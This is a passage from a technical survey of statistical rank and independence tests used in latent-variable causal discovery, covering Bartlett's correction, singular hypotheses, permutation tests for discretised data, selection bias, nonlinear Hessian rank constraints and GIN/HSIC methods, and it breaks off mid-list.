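The multiplier is smaller than N because of a correction by the statistician Maurice Bartlett. Canonical correlations are the largest correlations available in the sample, so they pick up noise, and the uncorrected statistic tends to be too large for its chi-square distribution. The correction brings the statistic's mean closer to the number of degrees of freedom. It lowers the statistic only from 22.9 to 22.5 for the two-by-two block, but would lower it by 11% with 20 variables on each side and 200 observations.

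*A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2020) shows how much such a correction helps in a related test. With p variables and N observations, the chi-square approximation without the correction holds only if p²/N goes to zero as both grow. With the correction, p³/N² has to go to zero. At N = 1,000, p²/N reaches 1 at about 32 variables, while p³/N² reaches 1 at 100. The correction therefore lets the test handle more variables, but does not make it suitable for blocks with thousands of them.

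Uurtio and colleagues use a further refinement by D. N. Lawley that accounts for the r correlations set aside. Its multiplier is N − r − (p + q + 1)/2 plus the sum of 1/cᵢ² over those correlations. In the two-by-two example, this raises the statistic from 22.5 to 22.8. If the largest correlation were 0.1 instead of 0.589, the last term would add 100 to the multiplier, so the refinement can be unreliable when that correlation is weak.

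The chi-square distribution also fails in this case. *The likelihood ratio test for rank in bivariate canonical correlation analysis* (Nielsen, 1999) studies the test that the smaller of two canonical correlations is zero. The usual limiting distribution applies only if the larger one is not zero, which is the same condition as for the tetrad. If the two pairs of variables are unrelated, the statistic for rank at most 1 has a mean of about 0.43 in large samples, compared with 1 for the chi-square distribution, so the test rejects too rarely. This is harmless when the rank is 0, but it becomes a problem when two very weak dependencies make the rank 2, because the two cases are hard to distinguish.

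### Errors in the published formulas

Two papers on causal discovery print versions of this formula that differ from the one above. Uurtio and colleagues give the same sum and degrees of freedom as the version above. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications*, which cites Bartlett, gives the same sum, degrees of freedom and multiplier. Kjetil posted code for the case r = 0 to an R mailing list, based on Anderson's textbook, and it uses the same multiplier and pq degrees of freedom.

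In *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, the sum in the test statistic runs from 1 to max(p, q), although the degrees of freedom are (p − r)(q − r). The upper limit is harmless if the nonexistent correlations beyond min(p, q) count as zero. The lower limit matters because it includes the correlations that the null hypothesis allows. For {X1, X2} against {X4, X5}, the true canonical correlations are 0.322 and 0. With 200 observations, the printed formula would give about 21.5 on one degree of freedom and reject a true rank of 1. This is probably a misprint, because a program that used the formula would find hardly any clusters.

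*Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) correctly starts the sum at k + 1 for a null hypothesis of rank at most k. But it gives the degrees of freedom as (P − k + 1)(Q − k + 1), where P and Q are the sizes of the two sets. For k = 0 and a two-by-two block, this formula gives nine degrees of freedom, but the matrix has only four entries.

The likely cause is a difference in numbering. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) gives the same degrees of freedom, but its k is the position of the first correlation that the null hypothesis sets to zero. Its sum starts at k, so k = r + 1 and the expression becomes (P − r)(Q − r).

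An analyst who copied the 2025 formula would use four degrees of freedom instead of one to test for rank at most 1 in a two-by-two block. The threshold would rise from 3.84 to 9.49, and the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 0.2% of the time instead of 5%. It would also fail to reject more false null hypotheses, leading to more false merges. But Dong, Ng and colleagues report that the test's p-values are uniformly distributed on continuous data, as they should be under a true null hypothesis. This suggests that their code uses the correct degrees of freedom.

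### Estimating the rank one step at a time

A single test only shows whether the data are compatible with a rank of at most r. To estimate the rank, the analyst tests rank 0, then rank at most 1, and so on, and takes the first value that is not rejected. If every test rejects, the estimate is min(p, q). The table shows the results of this procedure for two blocks from the 18-variable example, with 200 observations and sample correlations equal to the true ones.

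| Block | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | Threshold at 0.05 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X1, X4} and {X2, X5} | Rank 0 | 106.1 | 4 | 9.49 | Reject |
| {X1, X4} and {X2, X5} | Rank at most 1 | 22.5 | 1 | 3.84 | Reject, so the rank is 2 |
| {X1, X2} and {X4, X5} | Rank 0 | 21.5 | 4 | 9.49 | Reject |
| {X1, X2} and {X4, X5} | Rank at most 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.84 | Do not reject, so the rank is 1 |

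Uurtio and colleagues give a simulated example with 60 observations, four variables on one side and three on the other. The three sample canonical correlations are 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92. At a significance level of 0.01, the test statistics for ranks 0, 1 and 2 are 296.8, 154.6 and 71.0, and the thresholds are 26.2, 16.8 and 9.21. Each statistic exceeds its threshold, so the estimated rank is 3. Correlations this high leave little doubt about the rank even in a small sample, but correlations between the children of different latent variables are usually much lower.

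The significance level limits the probability of overestimating the rank, but not of underestimating it by stopping too early. Running several tests on one block does not require a stricter level, because the procedure can overestimate the rank only if the test at the true rank falsely rejects.

Winkler and colleagues point out that a later test in the sequence can have a smaller p-value than an earlier one. The procedure must still stop at the first failure to reject, because each later test presupposes that the earlier ones rejected.

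At k = 1, the cluster search depends only on whether the rank is at most 1, so it could skip the test of rank 0. Running the full sequence makes false merges slightly more likely, because the search then accepts a rank of at most 1 if either test fails to reject. The difference is small when the variables are clearly correlated, as they are in both blocks of the table.

### Choosing a rank with an information criterion

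An information criterion selects the rank r with the lowest total of misfit and penalty, without using a significance level. The misfit is −N · Σ log(1 − cᵢ²), summed over the correlations beyond the first r. The penalty for each of the r(p + q − r) free numbers in the block is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and log N in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The table gives the totals for {X1, X4} against {X2, X5}, again with 200 observations.

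| Rank | Misfit | Free numbers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108.0 | 0 | 108.0 | 108.0 |
| 1 | 22.9 | 3 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 8.0 | 21.2 |

Both criteria choose rank 2. Going from rank 1 to rank 2 adds one free parameter, so AIC requires the misfit to fall by more than 2, and BIC by more than log 200 = 5.3. These thresholds are equivalent to tests at levels of about 0.16 and 0.02. For BIC the level falls as the sample grows, reaching 0.002 at 10,000 observations, so the probability of overestimating the rank goes to zero, which a consistent search requires and AIC does not achieve.

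The usual justification for BIC does not fully apply to models with latent variables. Drton and colleagues note that singularities complicate its use in exploratory factor analysis. At these points the model loses dimensions, so counting its free parameters no longer measures its complexity correctly.

BIC can also be much too strict for wide blocks. When the search tests {X1, X4} against the other 16 variables, rank 2 has 15 more free parameters than rank 1. With 200 observations, BIC chooses rank 2 only if the misfit falls by more than 15 × 5.3 = 79.5. The typical fall is about 50, including about 15 from noise, so BIC would usually choose rank 1 and the search would falsely merge X1 and X4. AIC requires a fall of only 30, and the chi-square test at a level of 0.05 requires about 25, so both would usually keep the two variables apart. BIC would need roughly 430 observations to choose the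 correct rank in half of samples.

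## Rank tests when the standard assumptions fail

The chi-square thresholds assume that the true rank equals the rank in the null hypothesis, and that the data are a random sample of continuous, normally distributed variables with linear relations. Real data often break at least one of these assumptions. The test may then reject too often, which makes a bottom-up search miss clusters, or too rarely, which causes false merges.

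### True ranks below the rank tested

A test of rank at most 1 also has to work when the true rank is 0. Drton (2009), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Singularities*, explains geometrically why the chi-square distribution fails in that case. The sample estimate is a point, and the null hypothesis is a set of points in the same space. In a large sample, the likelihood ratio statistic is roughly the squared distance from the estimate to the nearest point of the set, measured in standard errors. Where the set looks like a straight line in a plane, only the noise perpendicular to the line contributes to this distance, so the statistic has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

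A singularity can make a test reject too rarely or too often, because the set has a different shape there. One of Drton's examples is a curve that crosses itself at right angles. At the crossing, the estimate is far from the set only if it is far from both branches, so a test at level 0.05 rejects with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. Another example is a curve with a sharp point, which looks like a half-line from close up. Half the time the noise falls beyond the end of the half-line, where both of its components contribute to the distance from the set, and the rejection probability rises to about 0.098.

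The set of matrices of rank at most 1 has a singularity at the zero matrix. If two pairs of variables are unrelated, the statistic for rank at most 1 behaves like the smaller squared singular value of a two-by-two matrix of standard normal noise. The statistic then has a mean of (4 − π)/2, which is Nielsen's figure of 0.43, and exceeds the threshold of 3.84 only about 0.35% of the time.

Bollen's tetrad test rejects even more rarely, because it estimates the tetrad's variance from the same covariances that are close to zero. The same effect appears in a simpler case, testing whether θ² = 0 instead of θ = 0. The usual approximation for the standard error of the squared estimate is twice the size of the estimate times its standard error. Dividing the squared estimate by this approximate standard error gives half the ratio that a direct test of θ would use, so the square of the result is a quarter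 of a chi-square variable.

For a tetrad of four zero covariances in normal data, the squared ratio is distributed as R²U²/4, where R² is chi-square with four degrees of freedom and U is uniform between 0 and 1. It exceeds 3.84 about once in 4,000 samples. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* attributes the tetrad test's known tendency to reject too rarely to this singularity rather than to small samples, so collecting more data would not fix it.

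Exact zeros are unlikely in a connected hierarchy, but Drton warns that the chi-square approximation may need a very large sample to be accurate close to a singularity. If the loadings in the 18-variable example fall to 0.3, X1 has a correlation of 0.09 with X2 and 0.044 with X5. With 200 observations, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.07. The block between {X1, X4} and {X2, X5} has rank 2, but its sample version looks much like that of unrelated variables. The test would rarely reject rank 1, and the search would merge X1 with X4.

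### Bootstrap tests for singular cases

A bootstrap estimates the distribution of a statistic by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the original one. The standard version can fail at a singularity because the sample covariances are never exactly zero, so the resamples come from a distribution slightly away from the singular point. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* mentions resamples smaller than the original sample as a remedy. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the distance from the singular point matters less.

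Chen and Fang's bootstrap keeps the full sample size and treats the rank as unknown. Its statistic is N times the sum of the squared singular values beyond the first r. The threshold comes from these steps:

1. Count the singular values of the sample matrix that exceed a cutoff, and use the count as a provisional rank. The cutoff shrinks as N grows, but more slowly than the sampling error.
2. Resample the data and subtract the original matrix from the new one, which leaves only noise.
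3. Keep the part of the noise in the directions where the provisional rank implies no dependence.
4. Find the singular values of that part. If the provisional rank is below r, drop as many of the largest ones as the difference. Sum the squares of the rest.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives the distribution of the statistic under the null hypothesis. The result depends on the cutoff, and Chen and Fang offer a two-step version that is less sensitive to it. They also show that earlier tests, which assume a rank of exactly r, can reject too often when the rank is lower. The step-by-step procedure, which starts at rank 0, avoids this but can greatly reduce power.

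Sturma, Drton and Leung address the related problem of constraints that are numerous as well as singular. Even 18 measured variables contain 3,060 sets of four, so a tree can imply more tetrad constraints than there are observations. Like *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models*, their method estimates each constraint by comparing products from two different observations. Averaging over all pairs of observations would be most precise, but that average is not approximately normal in the singular case. They instead average over a random selection of about as many pairs as there are observations. The random selection adds noise that is approximately normal even when every covariance is zero. The test statistic is the largest standardised violation of any constraint, and a bootstrap sets the threshold.

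The added noise reduces power. For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} in the original 18-variable example, 200 random pairs from 200 observations give a standard error of about 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the ordinary tetrad. The true value of 0.182 is then two standard errors from zero instead of four, so even a single test at the 0.05 level would miss it about half the time. Drawing 2,000 pairs would lower the standard error to 0.051, but the normal approximation would be less accurate in the singular case.

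### Heavy tails and unequal variances

The canonical correlation test works better on non-normal data than its derivation suggests. In the 18-variable example, X1 − X2 contains only the noise of X1 and X2, because L1 cancels. If all the noise terms are independent, this difference is independent of the other 16 variables. The sampling variance of the covariance between two independent variables depends only on their variances. The chi-square threshold for {X1, X2} is therefore correct in large samples even if the noise has heavy tails.

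The threshold fails when the noise terms are uncorrelated but not independent. This can happen in a survey if careless respondents give noisier answers to every question. Suppose a common random factor multiplies all the values in each observation, so that the data follow a multivariate t distribution with six degrees of freedom. The relevant sampling variances double, and so does the test statistic. At a nominal level of 0.05, a test with one degree of freedom rejects a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time. The test of {X1, X2} against the other 16 variables has 15 degrees of freedom and does so about 64% of the time, so the search would probably miss most of the six clusters.

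In 2000, the econometricians Robin and Smith published a rank test that fixes this problem. They estimate the variances and covariances of the matrix entries from the data, as Bollen's test does for the four covariances in a tetrad. Their statistic is still a sum of squares, but they compare it with a weighted sum of chi-square variables, with weights computed from those estimates. In the example with the t distribution, all 15 weights would be close to 2, so the threshold would double along with the statistic.

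Kleibergen and Paap (2006) change the statistic instead of the threshold. They isolate the part of the matrix that should be zero under the null hypothesis and standardise it by the inverse of its estimated covariance matrix. The resulting statistic has an ordinary chi-square distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom. With a suitable covariance estimate, the test also allows for dependent observations, such as successive tokens in a text.

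Both methods require estimating many more quantities than the normal-theory test does. When the search tests {L1, L2} through its surrogates, the block has 6 rows and 12 columns, and rank 1 leaves 5 × 11 = 55 entries that should be zero. Their covariance matrix has 1,540 distinct elements, and 200 observations give only a rough estimate of them. Kleibergen and Paap's test then inverts this matrix, which magnifies the errors. Robin and Smith's test does not need the inverse, so it also works when the matrix is singular. Neither test solves the problem of a true rank below r, since their limiting distributions are derived for a rank of exactly r.

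### Discretised data

Questionnaires usually record an attitude as one of a few ordered answers. The standard model assumes that each answer reflects a continuous normal variable, which cut points divide into categories. The rank theorem applies to the continuous variables, but the analyst has only the category codes.

How much the codes distort a rank depends on the cut points. Suppose Spearman's four subjects were recorded only as pass or fail, coded 1 and 0. If every pass mark were at the median, the tetrad of the coded correlations would be 0.0009 instead of 0, a difference too small to detect with an ordinary sample. If the pass mark were instead one standard deviation above the mean in Classics and English, and one below it in French and mathematics, the tetrad would be 0.072. A test on a few hundred pupils could then reject the true hypothesis of a single latent variable.

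*Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the continuous variables have a block of rank 1 but their discretized versions have one of rank 3, even with infinite data. The canonical correlation test also fails when it uses maximum likelihood estimates of the underlying variables' correlations, because these estimates vary more than correlations computed from continuous data. For two unrelated variables, each split at its median, the variance is about 2.5 times as large. A test that assumes the continuous-data variance rejects independence about 21% of the time at a nominal level of 0.05.

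The Mixed data Permutation-based Rank Test (MPRT) replaces the chi-square distribution with one computed from shuffled data. To test whether the rank is at most k, it finds the canonical directions from the estimated correlations and sets aside the first k for each of the two sets of variables. If the null hypothesis is true and the data are normal, the remaining combinations from one set are independent of those from the other. Shuffling the observations of one set then does not change their joint distribution, so the statistics from many shuffles approximate the test statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis.

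When the data are category codes, the analyst cannot compute the combinations for each person because the underlying values are unknown. MPRT therefore shuffles the rows of codes in one set of variables, re-estimates the cross-correlations, and applies the original canonical directions to the new estimates. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original.

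The published description of MPRT works only for blocks with equal numbers of rows and columns. It keeps min(p, q) directions on each side. For {X1, X2} against 16 variables, that leaves one direction on each side after the first pair. The shuffled statistics would be around 1, while the original statistic, which uses all 15 remaining directions on the larger side, would be around 15 even when the null hypothesis is true, so the test would almost always reject it. Winkler and colleagues' permutation test keeps the extra directions on the larger side to avoid this problem. The MPRT code may do the same, given the error rates Dong and colleagues report.

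Those error rates come from 3,000 random trials for each comparison, with 200 shuffles per test. In the discretised data, two random cut points between −1.5 and 1.5 split each affected variable into three categories. MPRT rejected true null hypotheses at a rate "very close" to the nominal 0.05, as did the ordinary test when it had the original continuous values. The ordinary test failed to control this error rate when it used either the category codes or the estimated correlations. As the sample grew, MPRT missed fewer false null hypotheses, but the ordinary test did not improve in this way on either the codes or the estimated correlations. On fully continuous data, MPRT and the ordinary test performed almost identically. There is no theory yet for MPRT's power.

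Using 200 shuffles also limits how strict the test can be, because its p-values move in steps of 0.005. RLCD uses 0.005 as the significance level in its search for latent variables, so an analyst who wants to use MPRT at that level or below needs many more shuffles.

Dong and colleagues also used MPRT inside the PC algorithm on partly discretised data. The table compares MPRT with the Fisher-Z test (the standard test of partial correlation), a kernel test, and the two faulty rank tests. The first figure is F1, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that the algorithm finds. A perfect F1 is 1. The second figure is the average number of wrong or missing links.

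| Test | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPRT | 0.84, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.96, 0.20 |
| Fisher-Z | 0.81, 1.20 | 0.80, 1.20 | 0.78, 1.40 |
| Kernel test | 0.81, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Rank test on codes | 0.75, 1.60 | 0.79, 1.60 | 0.77, 1.80 |
| Rank test on estimated correlations | 0.80, 1.40 | 0.85, 1.30 | 0.83, 1.60 |

At 500 observations, MPRT is barely ahead of Fisher-Z. The gap widens with more data, mainly because MPRT improves. Fisher-Z also gets slightly worse, which would be expected if larger samples make the distortion from the codes easier to detect. The experiment concerns links between measured variables, so it does not test how well MPRT finds clusters.

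The only evidence here is an application of RLCD with MPRT to a Big Five personality questionnaire with nearly 20,000 respondents and five possible answers per question. From seven questions about openness, Dong and colleagues found one latent variable for openness in general and another for having many ideas. From six questions about neuroticism, they found one for emotions and one for stress. Nobody knows the true graph for these questions, so the results cannot be checked against it. When the researchers treated the answer codes as continuous, nearly all the p-values were tiny, and they had to lower the significance level to around 10⁻¹⁰ to find any structure. Discretisation may not be the only cause of the tiny p-values, because with so many respondents a test can also detect small departures from the linear model.

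### Selected samples

All the tests so far assume that the sample represents the population. If people with certain traits are more likely to answer a survey, the covariances among respondents differ from those in the population, and the ranks can differ too.

Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, begin with four independent normal variables of variance 1. The sample includes only cases in which X1 − 2·X2 + 3·X3 − 4·X4 lies between 3 and 10. Selection reduces the variance of this total from 30 to about 3.5 and creates correlations among the four variables. Each new covariance is proportional to the product of the two weights, which gives this block:

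| | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.088 | 0.118 |
| X2 | 0.177 | −0.236 |

The determinant is zero, as are the other two tetrads, so a rank test would suggest one latent variable where there is none. The signs still differ from those of a one-parent model, in which the product of the three covariances among X1, X2 and X3 would be positive because it equals the square of the product of their loadings. In the selected sample the product is negative. But if selection kept only the extreme totals, it would increase the variance of the total and reverse all the signs, and the covariances would exactly match those of a one-parent model.

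Dai and colleagues extend the rank theorem to such samples. Selection may depend on k weighted totals, each with or without random noise, and a case enters the sample only if every total falls in its permitted range. The rank of a block after selection is the smallest number of variables that separate its two sets once the k totals are added to both, minus k. In the example, the total must be counted once for each side, so the rank is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The variables must be normally distributed before selection, but the noise in the totals can have any distribution.

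Selection can also raise a rank and hide a real cluster. If selection in the 18-variable example depends on X1 + X4, the pair {X1, X2} has rank 2 against the other variables, while {X2, X3} still has rank 1. This would make X1 hard to place in the search. If selection depends only on the latent variables, the clusters remain, and only the relations among the latent variables change.

The simulations covered this easier case, with 5 to 20 latent variables that each had two or three measured children. They kept only samples for which every selection total fell between its 40th and 60th percentiles. Dai and colleagues gave their method the correct clusters and used rank tests to recover the relations among the latent variables. It made fewer errors than three standard algorithms in every setting, but those algorithms were given only one measured child per latent variable. The results are averages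 over five runs, and the simulations did not test whether the clusters can be found from selected data.

When applied to the World Values Survey, the same method suggested that trust in other people influences who responds in Canada, China and Germany. This is plausible, but there is no independent record of the selection process to check it against.

### Nonlinear relations

If a measured variable depends nonlinearly on its latent parent, one latent variable can produce a covariance block of rank 2 or more. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the covariance block with a matrix of second derivatives. Each entry is the second derivative of the log joint density with respect to one variable from the first set and one from the second. For normal data, this cross-Hessian has the same rank as the covariance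 block. In general, the matrix varies from point to point.

Their theorem bounds the rank of the cross-Hessian by the number of latent variables that separate the two sets. It requires the derivative of the measured variables' log-density, given the latent variables, to be linear in the latent values when the measured values are fixed. The model X = exp(L + ε) with normal noise meets this condition. So do other invertible transformations of a linear normal model, although an analyst who knew the transformation could reverse it and use an ordinary rank test. For other nonlinear relationships the condition holds only approximately, and the bound on the error is tighter when the measured variables determine the latent values more precisely.

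The main difficulty is estimation. A covariance is an average over the sample, but the cross-Hessian requires the density itself and its first and second derivatives at particular points. Li and colleagues estimate the density by placing a smooth bump of width h on each observation. With s variables in the two sets together, their error bound is proportional to

h² + √(log(C/η) / (N·h^(s+4))),

where C is a constant and η is the probability that the bound fails. A narrow bump reduces the first term but increases the second. With the best choice of h, the error shrinks roughly like N^(−2/(s+8)). Halving it takes 64 times as many observations for four variables, compared with four times as many for a covariance. For a block with all 18 variables of the example, it would take about 8,000 times as many.

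The program counts the singular values above a cutoff at several points and takes the most common count as the rank. A bootstrap sets the cutoff, but Li and colleagues do not claim that the method finds the correct rank, even with unlimited data. The method therefore has no significance level in the usual sense.

They tested it with 200 to 9,000 observations and 4 to 10 latent variables. They used the same search as FOFC to find clusters and a version of PC to link the latent variables. The measured variables depended on their parents through four kinds of curve. The F1 score for the links among latent variables fell from 0.962 with 4 latent variables to 0.923 with 10. No competing method scored above 0.513 at any size.

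These scores depend heavily on clean measurements. The table shows results for four latent variables with three measured children each and 3,000 observations. The coefficients on the curves lie between 2 and 5, so even the noisiest setting is not extreme.

| Standard deviation of the noise | F1 for clusters | F1 for links among latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| 0.50 | 0.939 | 0.847 |
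| 0.75 | 0.866 | 0.728 |
| 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.543 |

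## Independence tests in hierarchy discovery

Rank tests use only covariances, so in the 18-variable example they cannot determine whether M1 causes M2 or M2 causes M1. Independence tests use the whole distribution of the data, which can reveal the direction if the noise is not normally distributed. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, built a search for latent variables on such tests. To check their generalised independent noise (GIN) condition, the analyst combines some measured variables so that their latent parents cancel out, then tests whether the remainder is independent of other measured variables.

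### Cancelling a latent variable

Suppose L has variance 1 and three children, X1 = aL + ε1, X2 = bL + ε2 and X3 = cL + ε3. The covariance of X1 with X3 is ac, and that of X2 with X3 is bc. Subtracting the right multiple of X2 from X1 gives a remainder with no covariance with X3:

E = X1 − (ac/bc)·X2 = X1 − (a/b)·X2 = ε1 − (a/b)·ε2.

L has cancelled even though it is unobserved. The remainder contains only the noise of X1 and X2, while X3 contains only L and its own noise, so the remainder is independent of X3.

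The analyst divides the measured variables into two sets, Y and Z, and looks for weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of Y uncorrelated with every variable in Z. The generalized independent noise (GIN) condition holds if this sum is also independent of Z. Cancelling k latent variables takes k + 1 variables in Y, the same number as the rank-based search needs.

The condition should fail when the variables in Y have different parents. In the 18-variable example, let Y be {X1, X4} and Z be {X2}. X1 and X4 have covariances of 0.49 and 0.240 with X2, so the remainder is X1 − 2.04·X4. The remainder contains −0.51·M1 and 0.7 times the noise of L1, while X2 contains 0.49·M1 and 0.7 times the same noise. The M1 terms contribute −0.25 to the covariance between the remainder and X2, and the noise terms contribute +0.25. The covariance is therefore zero, but the remainder and X2 still depend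 on the same two sources.

### Why the noise must be non-Gaussian

If all the noise is Gaussian, this remaining dependence disappears, because jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* that GIN always holds in that case, so GIN cannot distinguish between graphs. However, the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem states that two weighted sums of independent variables are dependent if they share any non-Gaussian component.

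The proof for normal noise assumes that suitable weights exist. For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5}, no weights cancel all the covariances, because the block has rank 2. The closest choice is X1 − X4, which has a correlation of 0.20 with X2 and −0.20 with X5. An independence test can detect these correlations with a few hundred observations, but it then uses the same information as a rank test.

Evidence beyond the covariances can be much weaker. When {X1, X4} is tested against X2 alone and every noise term has a Laplace distribution, which has moderately heavy tails, the squared remainder and squared X2 have a correlation of only 0.029. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% power at the 0.05 level requires about 9,300 observations. This sample size is only a rough guide for HSIC, the test described below, because HSIC is also sensitive to other patterns.

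The direction between M1 and M2 depends entirely on such evidence. If M1 causes M2, then X1 and X10 satisfy GIN against X4, another descendant of M1, but not against X13, another descendant of M2. Against X4, the remainder is X1 − 1.43·X10, and M1 cancels. Against X13, the remainder is X1 − 0.7·X10, and both it and X13 contain M1 and the noise of M2. With Laplace noise, their squares have a correlation of 0.012, which would take about 54,000 observations to detect with the same power.

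In return, GIN needs fewer measured variables. The theorems of Xie and colleagues (2020) require 2k pure measured children for a set of k latent variables, compared with 2k + 1 for methods based on tetrads.

### The kernel independence statistic

GIN algorithms usually test independence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It measures whether observations that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. Sen and Sen (2013), in *On Testing Independence and Goodness-of-fit in Linear Models*, use a Gaussian kernel, which gives observations i and j of a variable U the similarity

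k(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) = exp(−(Uᵢ − Uⱼ)²/σ²).

The similarity is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. The analyst computes the similarities for every pair of observations, once for each variable, and puts them in two N-by-N matrices. Centring each matrix makes its rows and columns average zero. The statistic is then

**HSIC = (1/N²) · Σ K̃ᵢⱼ·L̃ᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j,**

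where K̃ and L̃ are the centred matrices. With a Gaussian kernel, the population value is zero only if the variables are independent.

If the two variables are independent, N·HSIC converges to a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. The weights depend on the kernels and on the distributions of both variables, so there is no universal threshold like 3.84. The threshold is usually set by shuffling one variable many times and recomputing the statistic each time. If the variables are dependent, the HSIC estimate is roughly normal around a positive value, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N, as *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) sets out. N·HSIC therefore grows in proportion to N, and the test's power approaches 1.

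How soon that happens depends on the strength of the dependence, the kernel width and the number of variables. With very wide kernels, HSIC is proportional to the squared covariance. When Z has one variable, the GIN weights make the sample covariance exactly zero, so a test with these kernels would never reject. With very narrow kernels, almost no two observations count as similar.

In Sen and Sen's simulations, an independence test detected a missing interaction less often when there were more predictors. They generated data in which the outcome depended on the product of two predictors, fitted a linear model without that product, and tested whether the residual was independent of the predictors. With 100 observations and the same coefficient on the product, the test rejected independence in 89% of samples with two predictors, 55% with four and 19% with six. In another experiment, the variance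 of the noise depended on one of four predictors. When this dependence was strongest, doubling the sample from 100 to 200 observations raised the rejection rate from 41% to 90%.

### Combining several p-values

To avoid testing the remainder against all of Z at once, Xie and colleagues test it against each variable separately and combine the p-values with Fisher's method. The combined statistic is

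−2 · Σ log pᵢ, summed over the c tests,

which they compare with a chi-square distribution with 2c degrees of freedom. Separate tests lose nothing in principle. If every noise term is non-Gaussian and the remainder is independent of each variable in Z, it shares no noise with any of them, so it is independent of the whole set.

The chi-square distribution, however, requires the p-values to be independent. Here they are not, because every test uses the same remainder and the variables in Z are correlated. In the extreme case where 16 tests always give the same p-value, the combined test rejects a true null hypothesis about 24% of the time at a nominal level of 0.05. The variables in the 18-variable example are only moderately correlated, so the actual inflation should be much smaller.

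Fisher's method can also dilute strong evidence from a single variable. If one of 16 p-values is 0.001 and the others are 0.5, the statistic is 34.6, well below the rejection threshold of 46.2. Comparing each p-value with the significance level divided by 16, about 0.003, would reject the null hypothesis.

### The error from estimated weights

So far the weights have been exact, but an analyst has to estimate them from sample covariances. Let r be the true ratio a/b and r̂ its estimate. The remainder is then

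Ê = X1 − r̂·X2 = E − (r̂ − r)·X2.

Since X2 contains bL, the remainder still contains the term −(r̂ − r)·bL. For X1, X2 and X3 in the 18-variable example, r̂ has a standard error of about 2.06/√N. The coefficient of L in the remainder is therefore typically about 0.10 with 200 observations and 0.01 with 20,000.

This trace does not become negligible for the test as N grows. HSIC behaves like a squared measure of dependence, so a trace of order 1/√N changes it by an amount of order 1/N. The statistic's ordinary fluctuations under independence, and therefore the test's threshold, are also of order 1/N.

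Sen and Sen prove that this happens with residuals from a least-squares regression. The limiting distribution of N·HSIC contains extra terms from the estimated coefficients. The usual shuffling test is invalid because shuffling the residuals, unlike shuffling the true errors, changes their joint distribution with the predictors. *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2026) finds a similar extra term for fitted time-series models. Neither theorem directly covers GIN's weights, which are not least-squares coefficients, but the same argument about orders of magnitude applies.

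A simpler test shows roughly how large the error can be. In this test, the analyst only checks whether the sign of the remainder is correlated with X3, using the threshold for known weights at a level of 0.05. If the remainder is normal, the test rejects a true null hypothesis only about 0.1% of the time in large samples, because the estimated weights force the covariance with X3 to zero and so reduce the correlation with the sign. This also lowers the test's power, which leads to false merges. But if one remainder in ten comes from a normal distribution with ten times the usual standard deviation, the test rejects a true null about 36% of the time. The few extreme values make the weights erratic, and the trace of L left in the remainder then changes the signs of many small remainders. A search with that error rate would miss clusters.

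HSIC with an ordinary threshold could also reject too often or too rarely. Xie and colleagues (2020) describe no correction for the estimated weights in their test. Their experiments measure errors in the final graph, not the rejection rates of single tests, so they do not show how large the effect is for GIN.

*Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) proves that a version of HSIC for several variables converges to the same value with estimated residuals as with true ones. This convergence is enough to rank candidate graphs in large samples, but it does not ensure a correct error rate, which depends on differences of order 1/N.

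Sen and Sen's solution is a bootstrap that repeats the estimation. They draw predictors and residuals independently, build new outcomes from the fitted model, refit the model and recompute HSIC. Under the null hypothesis, their test rejected in 4% to 6% of samples in most settings, but in only 1% with six predictors and 100 observations. *New HSIC-based tests for independence between two stationary multivariate time series* (2018) uses a similar bootstrap. For GIN, an analyst could keep the observed pairs (X2, X3), attach randomly drawn remainders, rebuild X1 and re-estimate the weights. However, Sen and Sen's proof does not extend to that procedure.

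Another option is to estimate the weights on one part of the data and test on the rest. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) does this with a version of HSIC that averages over blocks of B observations. With n observations for estimation and m for testing, the error in the test statistic is of order √(mB/n). This error vanishes only if n is much larger than mB, so the argument does not justify an equal split, and a very unequal split leaves little data for the test.

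### A recursive search for non-Gaussian hierarchies

The 2020 algorithm requires every latent variable to have measured children. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure*, extend it to hierarchies with an algorithm called Latent Hierarchical Model Estimation (LaHME). Each latent variable must have at least three neighbours, two of which are pure children. Starting with all the measured variables in the active set, LaHME repeats three steps:

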